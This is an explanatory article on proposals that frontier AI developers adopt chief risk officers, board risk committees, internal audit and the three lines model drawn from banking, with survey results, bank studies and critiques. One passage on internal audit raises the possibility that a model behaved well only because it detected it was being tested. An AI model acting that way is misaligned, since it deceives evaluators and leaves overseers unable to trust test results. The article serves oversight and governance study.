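# Chief risk officers and board risk committees at AI developers: the proposal, its critics and its adoption

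## What do chief risk officers and board risk committees do, and where do they come from?

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive responsible for how a company manages its risks. A board risk committee is a group of directors, mostly from outside management, who oversee that work. Big banks have both, and in the United States federal regulation requires them to. Since 2022, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have argued that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should have both too, along with an internal audit unit like those at banks. Their proposal takes almost all its vocabulary from banking.

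### Directors, executives and risk

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the broad direction of the business. Management, meaning the chief executive and everyone below, runs the business. A few directors may also be executives of the company. The others, called outside or non-executive directors, work part-time and usually have careers elsewhere.

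Outside directors learn most of what they know about the company from its executives, the people they are there to oversee. Bank supervisors recognised this problem well before the financial crisis. In *Enhancing Corporate Governance for Banking Organisations* (1999), the Basel Committee, a standing forum of bank supervisors then drawn from twelve countries, told boards to use their auditors as "an independent check on the information received from management".

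Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of an organisation's risks through one coordinated process, not department by department. For example, a bank's mortgage department may have a sensible exposure to house prices, while its traders own bonds backed by mortgages and a third department lends to builders. Each position looks fine to the manager who holds it, but together they leave the bank heavily exposed to the housing market. The CRO's job covers every department because nobody responsible for only one is likely to notice the combined risk.

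The CRO judges whether the total is too large by comparing it with the risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk that the board decides the company may take. A statement like "We lend cautiously" is too vague for a loan officer to apply, so banks express the appetite in numbers. Hamilton (2009), summarising a British review of bank governance, lists several ways to do this. A board can fix a ratio of risky assets, name the credit rating it wants to keep, or cap exposures and state how far managers may depart from the cap. It can also limit value at risk, an estimate of the loss that the bank should exceed only rarely, say on one trading day in a hundred.

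The board's risk committee is different from its audit committee, which most large companies also have. In the Basel Committee's description, the audit committee approves the appointment and dismissal of auditors, decides what they will examine and how often, reads their reports and makes sure that management fixes the problems they find. The risk committee receives regular figures on the bank's exposures, from bad loans to lawsuits, and oversees how senior managers handle them. A bank with accurate accounts and staff who follow the rules can therefore satisfy its audit committee while taking far more risk than its risk committee should accept.

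### Three lines and one loan

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for people who audit the organisations that employ them, publishes the best-known scheme for dividing up risk work, the three lines of defense. The current version dates from July 2020, when the institute shortened the name to the "Three Lines Model", explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence (IIA, 2020). Most people still use the old name.

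For example, suppose a bank's board has capped commercial property loans at 20% of the bank's lending, and a property developer asks to borrow $30 million.

The first line is the lending department. A loan officer studies the developer's accounts, has someone value the building, proposes an interest rate and grants the loan once a superior signs off. The department also owns the risk, which means that if the developer stops paying, it bears the loss and has to deal with it. The IIA insists that this responsibility stays with the first line, however many specialists support it.

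The second line is the CRO's department, often alongside compliance staff. They helped write the lending policy, split the board's 20% into limits for each office, and track the running total. They notice that this loan would take commercial property to 21%. They can object, and they can help the lenders stay within the limit, perhaps by making a smaller loan or sharing it with a second bank. If the head of lending still wants to go ahead, the CRO takes the matter to the chief executive and, if the bank has given the CRO direct access to the board, to the risk committee. The IIA describes the second line's job as "expertise, support, monitoring and challenge", which doesn't include a veto, though a bank may grant one.

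Internal audit, the third line, comes in months later. The auditors check a sample of loan files to see whether the officers followed the policy, but they do not reassess whether the developer was a good credit risk. They also check whether the risk department's 21% figure was correct, whether anyone reported it, and whether anyone acted on it. They report their findings to management and to the board, normally through the audit committee.

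External assurance providers, such as accounting firms, are outside the three lines. The board or a regulator may want a further opinion from them.

The IIA distinguishes the third line from the second by its independence from management. A CRO may report directly to the board, and a regulator may require this, but the CRO still takes part in management's decisions. Second-line staff are therefore "never fully independent from management". Internal auditors can be, provided that the board hires and fires the chief audit executive (the head of internal audit), approves the audit plan and its budget, and meets the chief audit executive without managers present. Auditors must also stay out of management's work. In some organisations, the chief audit executive has taken on part of the ERM programme. The IIA wants a qualified third party to audit that part, since nobody can credibly audit their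 own decisions. The IIA's 2026 report *Collaboration Without Compromise* still lists blended functions, and auditors who supervise risk staff, among the threats to independence.

The IIA treats the three lines as roles, not departments, and all three operate at once. One team, or even one person, can hold both first-line and second-line duties. This makes the model easy to adapt, but it also means that two companies with quite different arrangements can both truthfully claim to follow it.

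### From Basel to Walker

Nobody is sure where the three lines came from. People have suggested military, sporting and quality-control origins. The ingredients, at any rate, were there in the Basel Committee's 1999 guidance, which named four kinds of oversight that every bank should have:

- oversight by the board
- oversight by people who do not run the business areas day to day
- direct supervision within each business area
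- independent risk management and audit functions

The last item combines functions that the later model separates. The CRO was not yet a fully established role either. The guidance's examples of the senior managers a bank should have are the chief financial officer, the heads of divisions and the chief auditor. It describes risk committees as something that boards "in a number of countries" had found useful. But it already warns against paying managers for the volume of business they book, and against bosses who will not control a successful trader for fear of losing him.

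The phrase "three lines of defense" probably first appeared in print in 2003, in either a report on operational risk by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, or a paper by Roman Kräussl on the use of credit ratings in bank capital rules. It remained a specialist term until the 2007-2008 financial crisis, and many risk professionals heard of it only afterwards.

In February 2009, when several British banks were surviving on public money, the prime minister asked the banker David Walker to find out what had gone wrong in their boardrooms. Walker's *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (2009), published that November, started from the observation that banks in the same country, with the same markets and regulator, had come through the crisis in very different condition. Walker thought that only differences in how the banks were run could fully explain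 this. Banks also differ in their lines of business, which weakens the inference somewhat, although boards help choose those lines of business.

Walker's second argument was that the public has a stake in how a private company's board handles risk, even though it has no vote there. Shareholders in a failed bank lose only what they invested, but the crisis had shown that taxpayers were exposed to the remaining losses without any visible limit.

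City A.M.'s *Walker Review* briefly set out the recommendations on risk. The largest listed banks and life insurers should have a board risk committee separate from the audit committee. They should also have a CRO who takes part in risk decisions at the highest level, reports to that committee and can go directly to its chair. No one should be able to remove the CRO without the board's agreement. This matters because a chief executive who can sack the CRO at will has little to fear from the CRO's objections. Hamilton adds that outside directors were to chair the committee and form its majority.

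Most of Walker's recommendations were to work by "comply or explain", under which a listed company either follows a code or says publicly why it has not. But he thought the main failings of bank boards had much more to do with behaviour than with organisation, and that a bank with a weak chairman would not govern itself well merely because it had followed the right procedures.

Supervisors nevertheless recommended the three lines, the Basel Committee in its 2012 guidance on internal audit in banks and the European Banking Authority in its 2021 guidelines on internal governance. The IIA published its own first version in 2013.

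### The American rule

In the United States, a 2014 rule in the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires large bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, to have a risk committee and a CRO. The Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) applies to companies whose average total assets reach $50 billion. They have until the start of the ninth quarter after reaching that threshold, about two years, to comply. At $100 billion, companies instead fall under the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), which imposes the same duties and adds liquidity risk, the danger of running out of cash, to the committee's work.

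The risk committee must have a written charter from the board, report directly to the board, meet at least every quarter and keep full records. Risk must be its "sole and exclusive function", so a bank cannot assign the job to its audit committee. At least one member needs experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

The independence conditions apply to the person in the chair. The chair

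- must not be an officer or employee of the company, or have been one in the previous three years
- must not belong to the immediate family of anyone who is an executive officer or was one in the previous three years
- must count as an independent director under the securities regulator's rules or, if the company has no shares or other securities on a national exchange, under an exchange's listing standards.

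The regulation calls the whole committee "independent", but it sets no such tests for the other members and does not require the majority of outside directors that Walker recommended.

The CRO, too, must have experience of risk at a large, complex financial firm. The CRO oversees the setting of risk limits for the whole enterprise, monitors whether the business keeps to them, and tests the controls. The CRO also reports weaknesses and new risks to the risk committee at least once a quarter, and must ensure that the weaknesses are resolved promptly. The CRO's pay must be consistent with an objective view of the company's risks, so a bonus that grows with lending volume would be hard to justify. The CRO reports directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. This is central to the arrangement, because it gives an executive who works alongside the chief executive every day a duty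 to tell outside directors what is going wrong. Like the IIA's model, these requirements do not mention a veto.

The rule now covers fewer companies than it once did. An earlier version, preserved in LegalFix's *Section 252.22*, required publicly traded holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee. The current thresholds come from the Federal Register's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019). They were still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)*, the government's continually updated edition of the rules. The amendments the Federal Reserve (2026) listed in November concern stress tests.

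A second American regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), wants to go much further in the same direction. The OCC supervises national banks and has had its own risk governance guidelines for large banks since 2014. They grew out of a programme that began in 2010, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2025-51* (2025). In December 2025 the OCC proposed to raise the threshold for the guidelines from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, while keeping the power to include a smaller bank whose operations it judges highly complex or risky. Jarvis (2025) reported in *OCC Wants 'Heightened Standards' Only For Biggest Banks* that this would cut the number of banks under the guidelines from 38 to eight. The proposal would not change the Federal Reserve's separate rule for holding companies.

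### How many organisations use the three lines

Few laws outside banking require any of this, but the three lines model has spread widely. The largest survey, run by the IIA itself, had 14,518 respondents in 166 countries, about a quarter of them heads of internal audit (IIA, *A Global View of Financial Services Auditing*, 2015). In a report from the same survey, S. C. J. Huibers found that 75% said their organisation followed the model. This probably overstates adoption, because the calculation left out people who had never heard of the model, not everyone answered every question, and a survey of internal auditors was unlikely to reach companies that had none.

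A smaller survey, *Coordination challenges in implementing the three lines of defense model* (Bantleon, d'Arcy and colleagues, 2020), used answers from 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 88% said they had implemented the model, and among financial institutions the share was 96%. Implementing it did not ensure smooth coordination, and the trouble internal auditors had in working with other control functions varied a great deal between organisations. Both surveys measure use of the model as auditors report it, not whether using it reduces risk.

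## What would it look like inside an AI developer, and why do its advocates want it?

In 2022, Jonas Schuett, a legal researcher at GovAI, looked through public documents and found no sign of the three lines model at the big technology companies or the AI labs. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed that they adopt it and set out who would do what.

A bank's CRO mainly protects the bank from losses it cannot afford, whereas Schuett is chiefly concerned with harm to people outside the AI developer, and less with lawsuits or damage to the developer's reputation. Harm to outsiders sometimes hurts the developer too, since an accident can bring on a lawsuit, but a developer could also profit from a model that harms other people. Its CRO would then have to argue against the company's commercial interest, which a bank's CRO seldom has to do for long.

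### Who would do what

The first line is the people who build the models. At a smaller lab, responsibility starts with the research lead, the senior researcher in charge of a project. At a big technology company, it starts with the manager of each AI product. It then runs up through middle managers to a technical executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist. Schuett advises against splitting the top job between two executives, because that dilutes responsibility.

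These people look for ways a model could cause harm and test it for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. They reduce the risk by training the model further, protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, or limiting who can use it. They also tell the board how much risk remains.

The second line is a risk management team under the CRO and the legal and compliance staff. They supply expertise that researchers lack, write policies and train people to follow them. They also check whether the first line's risk work is succeeding, for example by tracking the number of incidents. Lawyers belong to the second line only while they advise, and to the first if their job is to make sure that the company obeys the law.

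Many developers already have safety, ethics or policy teams, but Schuett would generally not use them as the second line, because in practice they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. That reason is a little weak, since a company could give them that responsibility. A better reason is that safety researchers design many of the safeguards, so in the second line they would have to challenge their own work.

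Internal auditors, the third line, would interview research leads, sit in on development meetings and review the company's safety policies. They might also hire a red team of outsiders to attack a model and look for flaws the first two lines had missed.

Big technology companies and smaller labs would need different changes. Companies like Microsoft and Alphabet already had internal auditors, and most had risk managers, but these staff dealt mainly with business risks and paid little attention to what AI might do to society. Schuett wants such companies to widen the duties of their existing teams, because a separate AI risk team could make it unclear who is responsible for what. The smaller labs usually had neither risk managers nor internal auditors, so they would have to set up new teams or give the duties to existing staff. The second option is hard to reconcile with his advice about safety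 teams, since those teams are where a small lab would most likely find suitable people.

### Schuett's three arguments

A risk can go unmanaged because nobody is responsible for it, because two teams each assume the other is, or because the person responsible lacks the time or knowledge. Schuett argues that the three lines would close some of these gaps by giving each risk an owner and having auditors look for any gaps that remain.

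Schuett thinks it plausible that gaps in coverage contributed to some of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems causing harm, which includes several classed as moderate or severe. He offers this in response to the objection that such gaps are rare or involve only minor risks, but admits that it is speculation, as no public data show the causes. He also argues that a company needs both good people and a good structure, in response to the objection that people matter more.

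Schuett's second argument is about risks that someone is responsible for but manages badly. A company may rely on a single checklist of risks, fail to foresee the theft of an unreleased model, or misjudge a danger because of a clerical error. Internal auditors look for such failures and report them to the board. Schuett considers this one of the best arguments for the risk-management model. It is easier to accept than the first because it assumes only that some practices are flawed and that people who look for flaws find more of them.

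Developers could object that they already take great care when the stakes are high, especially before releasing a new model. Schuett accepts this for obvious cases but not for subtler ones, and notes that Anthropic itself has described how hard it is to evaluate models well. Developers might also say that some of their staff already do what internal auditors do. He replies that, as far as he knows, those people's main job is not to check the company's risk management, and that they are not independent of management.

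His third argument is that internal audit would give directors a source of information other than the executives they oversee. Outside auditors could do that too, but Schuett thinks they would often lack context, that companies would hesitate to show them secret research, and that their audits cover only a single point in time. He therefore wants companies to use both. A harder objection is that internal auditors in other industries have a reputation for stepping in too late and siding with the managers they are supposed to check. Schuett blames this on how companies set up the function and whom they hire. He urges AI developers to guard against it but does not show that they would do better than other industries have.

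He also lists side benefits, including easier hiring and cheaper borrowing, but expects little from most of them. He says the whole case is theoretical.

### What internal audit would add

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) covers the third line in more detail. The CRO tells the board how much risk the company is running, and the chief audit executive tells it how far it can trust the CRO's account.

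Suppose a CRO reports that a new model has passed every test for dangerous capabilities. An auditor could ask which capabilities nobody tested for, and whether laboratory results predict how the model will behave in the real world. The people who interpreted the results may also be the ones who built the model and want to release it. The model might have behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

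Auditors could also check whether a developer follows its own frontier safety framework, which is its policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included commitments to pause if safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities. Because a pause would be extremely expensive, the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate.

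Schuett's main example of an ill-informed board is OpenAI in November 2023, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them. Altman soon returned, and some of those directors left. Schuett says it is difficult to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

He also gives internal auditors a less common task, receiving complaints from whistleblowers. For example, an engineer may believe a model is dangerous while the research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. Internal auditors do not answer to the research lead, and because they work for the company, the engineer can share confidential information with them without leaking it.

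Schuett says the drawbacks of internal audit are friction, capture by senior managers and dependence on the quality of the auditors. Few people know both AI and auditing. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be good for society and perhaps for the company. He concludes that governments should eventually regulate frontier developers, possibly requiring internal audit, instead of relying on voluntary action.

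Schuett left open how the auditors would work from day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out the choices. Their first is what to audit:

- **The model.** Auditors check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are sound and whether the safeguards work. This gets closest to the danger, but the findings go out of date quickly and the work can hold up a release.
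- **The systems around it.** Auditors check who has access to unreleased models, whether monitoring catches misuse, and how staff respond to incidents. These controls change more slowly, and ordinary IT auditors have many of the necessary skills.
- **Governance.** Auditors check who makes decisions, what those people know and who can overrule them. This is the cheapest kind of audit and its findings last longest, but it can mistake good paperwork for good practice. The credit-reporting company Equifax had documented procedures for managing risk, yet it left known security flaws unpatched, and in 2017 attackers exploited them.

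An in-house audit team can keep the company's secrets, but outsiders may suspect that it isn't impartial. Auditors recruited from the safety teams would bring technical skill but might end up auditing controls they had recently helped design. An outside firm appears more independent but needs access to extremely sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when necessary.

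Timing is a harder problem. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, while major AI models have come out roughly every 110 days. An annual audit could therefore be three releases out of date by the time of the next audit. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks but gives the board less certainty than a full audit. Continuous, automated checks would be faster, but they are expensive to build and need supervision themselves.

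The auditors' conclusions also depend on what they are allowed to see. Without interviews and incident records, they can say that a control looks well designed but not that it works. They can say almost nothing about the model unless they see technical evidence such as logs and test results. Gomez and colleagues suggest limited, monitored access as a compromise. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, temporary access to some of its models' written reasoning.

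### An invented example: two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on the 15th of the month. On the 1st, an engineer discovers that the model can break into a practice computer network, which no earlier model managed to do. Under the risk appetite the board has already set, the company may release such a model only if its safeguards block at least 95% of attempts to misuse the ability.

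The engineer tells the research lead, who tells the chief technology officer. They are responsible for dealing with the risk, so they build a filter to refuse hacking requests and test it on 200 of them. It blocks 194, or 97%, and the chief technology officer wants to keep the launch date.

The CRO's team asks where the 97% came from and learns that the researchers tested the filter on the same 200 requests they had used to build it. The team writes 100 new requests, and the filter blocks only 71. The chief technology officer replies that few real users would be so inventive. The CRO has no veto, but takes both figures to the chief executive and to the chair of the board's risk committee, who calls a meeting for the 11th.

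Internal audit has no time for a new review, but in the spring it reported that the company's researchers often tested safeguards on the same material they had used to build them. The audit committee passed that report to the risk committee. The directors, few of whom could judge a filter themselves, now have independent grounds for believing the lower figure. They postpone the launch until the filter blocks 95% of requests that its builders have never seen. The auditors later check that the builders had not seen the requests used in the new test.

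In the same scenario without a CRO or internal audit, the engineer, the research lead and the chief technology officer do exactly what they did before. The chief technology officer tells the chief executive that the filter blocks 97% of hacking requests in testing, which is true and meets the board's limit. The model launches on the 15th. At their next quarterly meeting, the directors hear that staff found a problem and fixed it. Although nobody has lied, the company had no one independent of the launch whose job was to question the test.

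Neither ending is certain. A conscientious research lead might have written new requests without being asked, and a risk committee eager for revenue might have sided with the chief technology officer. The CRO's team also needed someone who could write a good hacking request. Without that person, the team would probably have accepted the 97%.

### What experts thought in 2023

In April and May 2023, GovAI asked experts whether labs should have these structures, in a survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). GovAI invited 92 people, mainly from AI labs, universities and civil society, and the 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks.

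Four of the statements were about risk governance. The table compares them with one of the most popular statements, that labs should assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them. "Agree" combines "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". Average ratings are on a scale from -2 to 2 and exclude "I don't know" answers.

| Labs should have | Number answering | Agree | Don't know | Average, lab staff | Average, others |
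|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise risk management | 51 | 56.9% | 25.5% | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| A chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 10.5% | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| A board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 10.8% | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| An internal audit team | 51 | 86.3% | 0% | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 1.96 | 1.82 |

Seven statements reached 98% agreement, including those on red teams and third-party model audits. Average agreement across all 50 statements was 85.2%, and of the four, only internal audit exceeded it. *New Survey*, a blog post about the results by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, describes "overwhelming support" for many practices, but none of its examples is a risk governance item.

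The lower figures mostly reflect uncertainty, not opposition. Only one person disagreed that labs should have a CRO, and only two disagreed that they should have a board risk committee. Excluding "don't know" answers, agreement rises to 88% for the CRO and 76% for enterprise risk management. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents did not know what enterprise risk management was, and said they should have explained it more clearly.

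Lab staff gave higher ratings overall, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. On risk governance, they rated the CRO and the board committee higher than others did, and internal audit and enterprise risk management lower. These differences are weak evidence of what lab staff prefer, because none of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant and only 12 people from outside the labs rated the CRO or the committee.

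In 2025 the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the survey. Both evaluators rated it highly but had reservations about its sample, wording and conclusions. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warned that safety-minded people may be over-represented. The survey team had already said that its invitation list probably favoured experts the team knew.

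The first evaluator also thought that the statements measured agreement in principle without making respondents weigh trade-offs, such as whether they would still support red teams if these significantly delayed a product. The statement about the CRO has the same problem, because it describes a senior executive responsible for risk management but does not say whether that person could delay a launch. The researchers who ran the survey agreed that abstract wording had probably raised the scores, but they called this "a feature, not a bug" because others could work out the details of popular ideas later.

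The second evaluator noted that some statements came from the labs' own practices, so it was unsurprising that lab staff agreed with them. This applies less to the risk governance items, since the labs did not appear to have those structures at the time. But the survey's lead author had already proposed them, which is a different reason for caution. The evaluator also questioned whether the results supported the conclusion that labs needed to improve their risk governance. The survey covered what labs should do, not how well their existing arrangements worked.

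In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) disclosed a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. The Unjournal's announcement, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, includes no reply from the survey team.

Nobody appears to have put the 2023 statements to a new group of experts. The closest newer survey is *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), in which 76 experts judged how effective various measures would be. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* collected the views of 166 experts between August and October 2024 on how to set thresholds for such systems.

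## Does the model work, and what do its critics say?

Schuett proposed the three lines model to AI developers while acknowledging that there was no good evidence that it reduces risk in any industry. He looked for high-quality studies of whether it helps organisations keep risks to an acceptable level, inform their boards or obey regulations, and found none. The closest evidence was a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark. Companies that followed first-line and second-line practices more closely had better financial results, but this does not show that they had lower risk. Howard Davies, a former chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, and Maria Zhivitskaya wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet set out a risk management system more carefully than this one, but they also called its effectiveness "untested".

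Researchers cannot randomly assign risk committees to some banks and not others, and they cannot easily compare organisations that have each adapted the model in their own way. The model did not prevent past scandals and crises, but Schuett considers this only weak evidence against it, because the companies involved may have applied it badly. The same defence could be made after any failure, which makes the model hard to refute.

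There is better evidence about its parts.

### Studies of CROs, committees and auditors

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored 72 large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management each year from 1995 to 2010. Four of the score's six components concerned the CRO: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.

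They compared each company's score with its tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses, in the following year. They measured tail risk as the average fall in the company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days, which was typically 4.7%. When the score was one standard deviation higher, this fall was 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, which would reduce it from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. The smaller effect comes from comparing companies with one another, and the larger from comparing each company with itself in other years.

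The results support the whole package better than any single part. When Ellul and Yerramilli measured the CRO's relative pay and the quality of board oversight separately, and compared each company with itself over time, neither had a significant link to tail risk. Simply appointing a CRO was clearly not enough, because the share of companies with one rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, and that included the companies that the financial crisis hit hardest.

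Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whether it matters whom the CRO reports to, using detailed data on 85 American banks. The banks' shares lost about a quarter of their value on average between July 2007 and December 2008. The CRO reported directly to the board at seven banks and to the chief executive at six. Compared with otherwise similar banks with neither reporting line, returns were about 24 percentage points better at the seven and about 28 points worse at the six.

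Those differences are very large, but they are based on 13 banks. Aebi and colleagues also did not test the arrangement that the Federal Reserve requires and Schuett recommends, in which the CRO reports to both.

Their result for risk committees supports the model less. A bank with a committee did about 31 points worse than one without, before accounting for how often the committee met. Each meeting per year offset about 5 points of that gap. A committee therefore had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did as well as a bank without one, and the Federal Reserve's rule requires only four. Only about 20 of the banks had a committee, so this threshold is a rough estimate. Banks with more independent directors, or more directors from finance, did no better in the crisis, and in some of the tests they did worse.

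On internal audit, Schuett cites a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany. The survey compared audited business units with unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. Comparing units within one company removes many differences between companies, but an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk. If auditors chose the units that looked riskiest, some of the decline might have happened anyway. Other studies he cites link internal audit to stronger controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud.

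### Did the risk managers cause the lower risk?

A cautious bank may lend carefully and also hire a powerful CRO. Its losses would then be small even if the CRO had no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. Companies with the highest tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than others over the following decade and did not strengthen it any faster.

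Comparing each company with itself over time accounts for a permanent culture of caution, but not for a change in attitude. After a bad year, a board might cut back risky lending and promote the CRO at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, which one board's change in attitude could not affect. The link between stronger risk management and lower tail risk remained. The method works only if the reforms at those other companies are related to the company's risk solely through its own score, which is debatable because banks of similar size often do similar business. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole result. Aebi and colleagues had no valid way to run such a test.

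The bias could also run the other way, because banks that plan to take large risks have more reason to hire strong risk managers, which would make those managers look less effective than they are. On balance, the studies make it more likely than not that a CRO with real standing reduces a bank's losses somewhat. They are much weaker evidence that any particular committee or reporting line helps.

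### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its parent company was large enough that the Federal Reserve's rule required it to have both a CRO and a risk committee. According to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023), the CRO stopped performing the role in April 2022 and left in October, and a successor took over only in December, so the bank had no working CRO for about eight months. The rule requires the CRO to report to the risk committee every quarter, so the committee should have noticed the gap.

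In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) reached four conclusions, the first being that the bank's board and management had failed to manage their risks. It also blamed its own supervisors, who had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and did too little about the weaknesses they found.

Defenders of the model can reply, correctly, that the bank was not following it during those eight months, but the bank had a CRO while it was buying the bonds. The bank was also able to abandon the model for most of a year even though the law required it and supervisors were watching. A company that adopts the model voluntarily would find it at least as easy to abandon.

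In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of a new independent review. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, they blamed SVB's failure on a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors, not on deregulation. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, pointed out that the findings are a reassessment of three earlier government reviews. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reported that, according to Bowman, supervisors had known of the bank's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed.

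If she is right, the supervisors had the information and failed to act on it. That matters for Schuett's proposal because an internal audit team and a CRO who reports to the board mainly supply information, which somebody else still has to act on.

### Objections from banking

Most general criticism of the three lines model comes from people who study banks. Schuett takes this criticism seriously, but treats it as a list of things to get right rather than a reason to drop the model.

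Arndorfer and Minto's 2015 critique started with the first line, which in a bank includes lenders and traders. Banks have often rewarded them for profit, so they put profit ahead of safety when the two conflicted. The model assigns duties but does not change anyone's pay. The second line can push back, but Ellul and Yerramilli raise the possibility that traders' bonuses grow so steeply with risk that no risk officer could restrain the traders. At an AI developer, researchers whose careers and shares depend on the next launch might be just as hard to restrain. A board that adopts the three lines should therefore look at pay too.

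Arndorfer and Minto also doubted the second line. Its staff may work so closely with the profit-seekers that they adopt the same attitude to risk, or they may know too little to challenge them. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, since the people who best understand trading are often former traders. The usual remedy is a separate reporting line to the board, and the seven banks that Aebi and colleagues identified provide a little evidence for it.

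Davies and Zhivitskaya discuss another complaint, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A loan officer who knows that two more teams will check a loan may be less careful with it. The IIA answers that the first line always owns the risk. That is clear on paper, but the review of Silicon Valley Bank found scattered decision-making even among officials whose only job was supervision.

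Zhivitskaya also reports the criticism that extra layers of oversight take time and money. Schuett replies that haste is expensive too, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost 9% of its market value, about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example does not help him much, because companies already have strong reasons to avoid public embarrassment. The delays that matter most to Schuett would prevent harm to other people, and the company might never recover the cost of those delays.

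The second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, without realising it. Internal auditors are supposed to catch such omissions, but senior managers have informal ways of influencing them. Schuett says that staying independent is a constant struggle for every internal audit team. He recommends outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards as a supplement.

Arndorfer and Minto would add external auditors and supervisory authorities as a fourth line that works closely with internal audit. Davies and Zhivitskaya reported the objection that more lines would overcomplicate the model, and that neither companies nor regulators wanted to restructure it. A fourth line also may not prevent failure, since Silicon Valley Bank collapsed even though its supervisors were in effect a fourth line.

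### Would it work at an AI developer?

Even conclusive evidence from banks would not show whether the model works at AI companies. Schuett notes that AI companies concentrate on research and that their products can cause a much wider range of harm. He thinks how a company implements the model probably matters more than whether it adopts it.

His list of limitations omits one objection. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by the fall in a company's shares, and Aebi and colleagues measured success by shareholders' returns and profits. If risk management had protected the banks by passing losses to their customers, it would have appeared as a success in both studies. The studies therefore cannot show that a CRO would protect people outside an AI developer. A board could address part of this problem by including harm to outsiders in its risk appetite, as in the invented example of the hacking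 filter. But shareholders have less reason to enforce such a limit than one that protects their own money.

Banks also have far more data on losses. A bank can estimate tail risk from about 250 trading days a year, whereas no AI developer has a record of past catastrophes. Schuett says that developers often have to rely on forecasts instead, and that their methods seem much less sophisticated than those of the nuclear and aviation industries. A developer's CRO would therefore have trouble saying whether a risk exceeded the board's limit, or proving a chief technology officer wrong if they disagreed.

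However, data did not always help the banks. Ellul and Yerramilli mention one explanation of the financial crisis, that managers judged risks by history and ignored events that looked unlikely. A developer's CRO would at least have no long, calm record to be misled by. Developers more clearly lack a supervisor with long experience and the power to examine the company from inside.

Another problem is that few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Training will not be enough, because no established method for auditing frontier AI existed when he wrote, and any new one might go out of date quickly. He also suggests that auditors use AI in their work. This could save a lot of labour, but the auditors would need a way to tell whether that AI was reliable.

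Expertise on the board may also have drawbacks. Aebi and colleagues cite research finding that banks whose directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. By analogy, a risk committee of AI researchers would understand a safety test better than one of retired bankers, but it might also share the company's enthusiasm for the next model.

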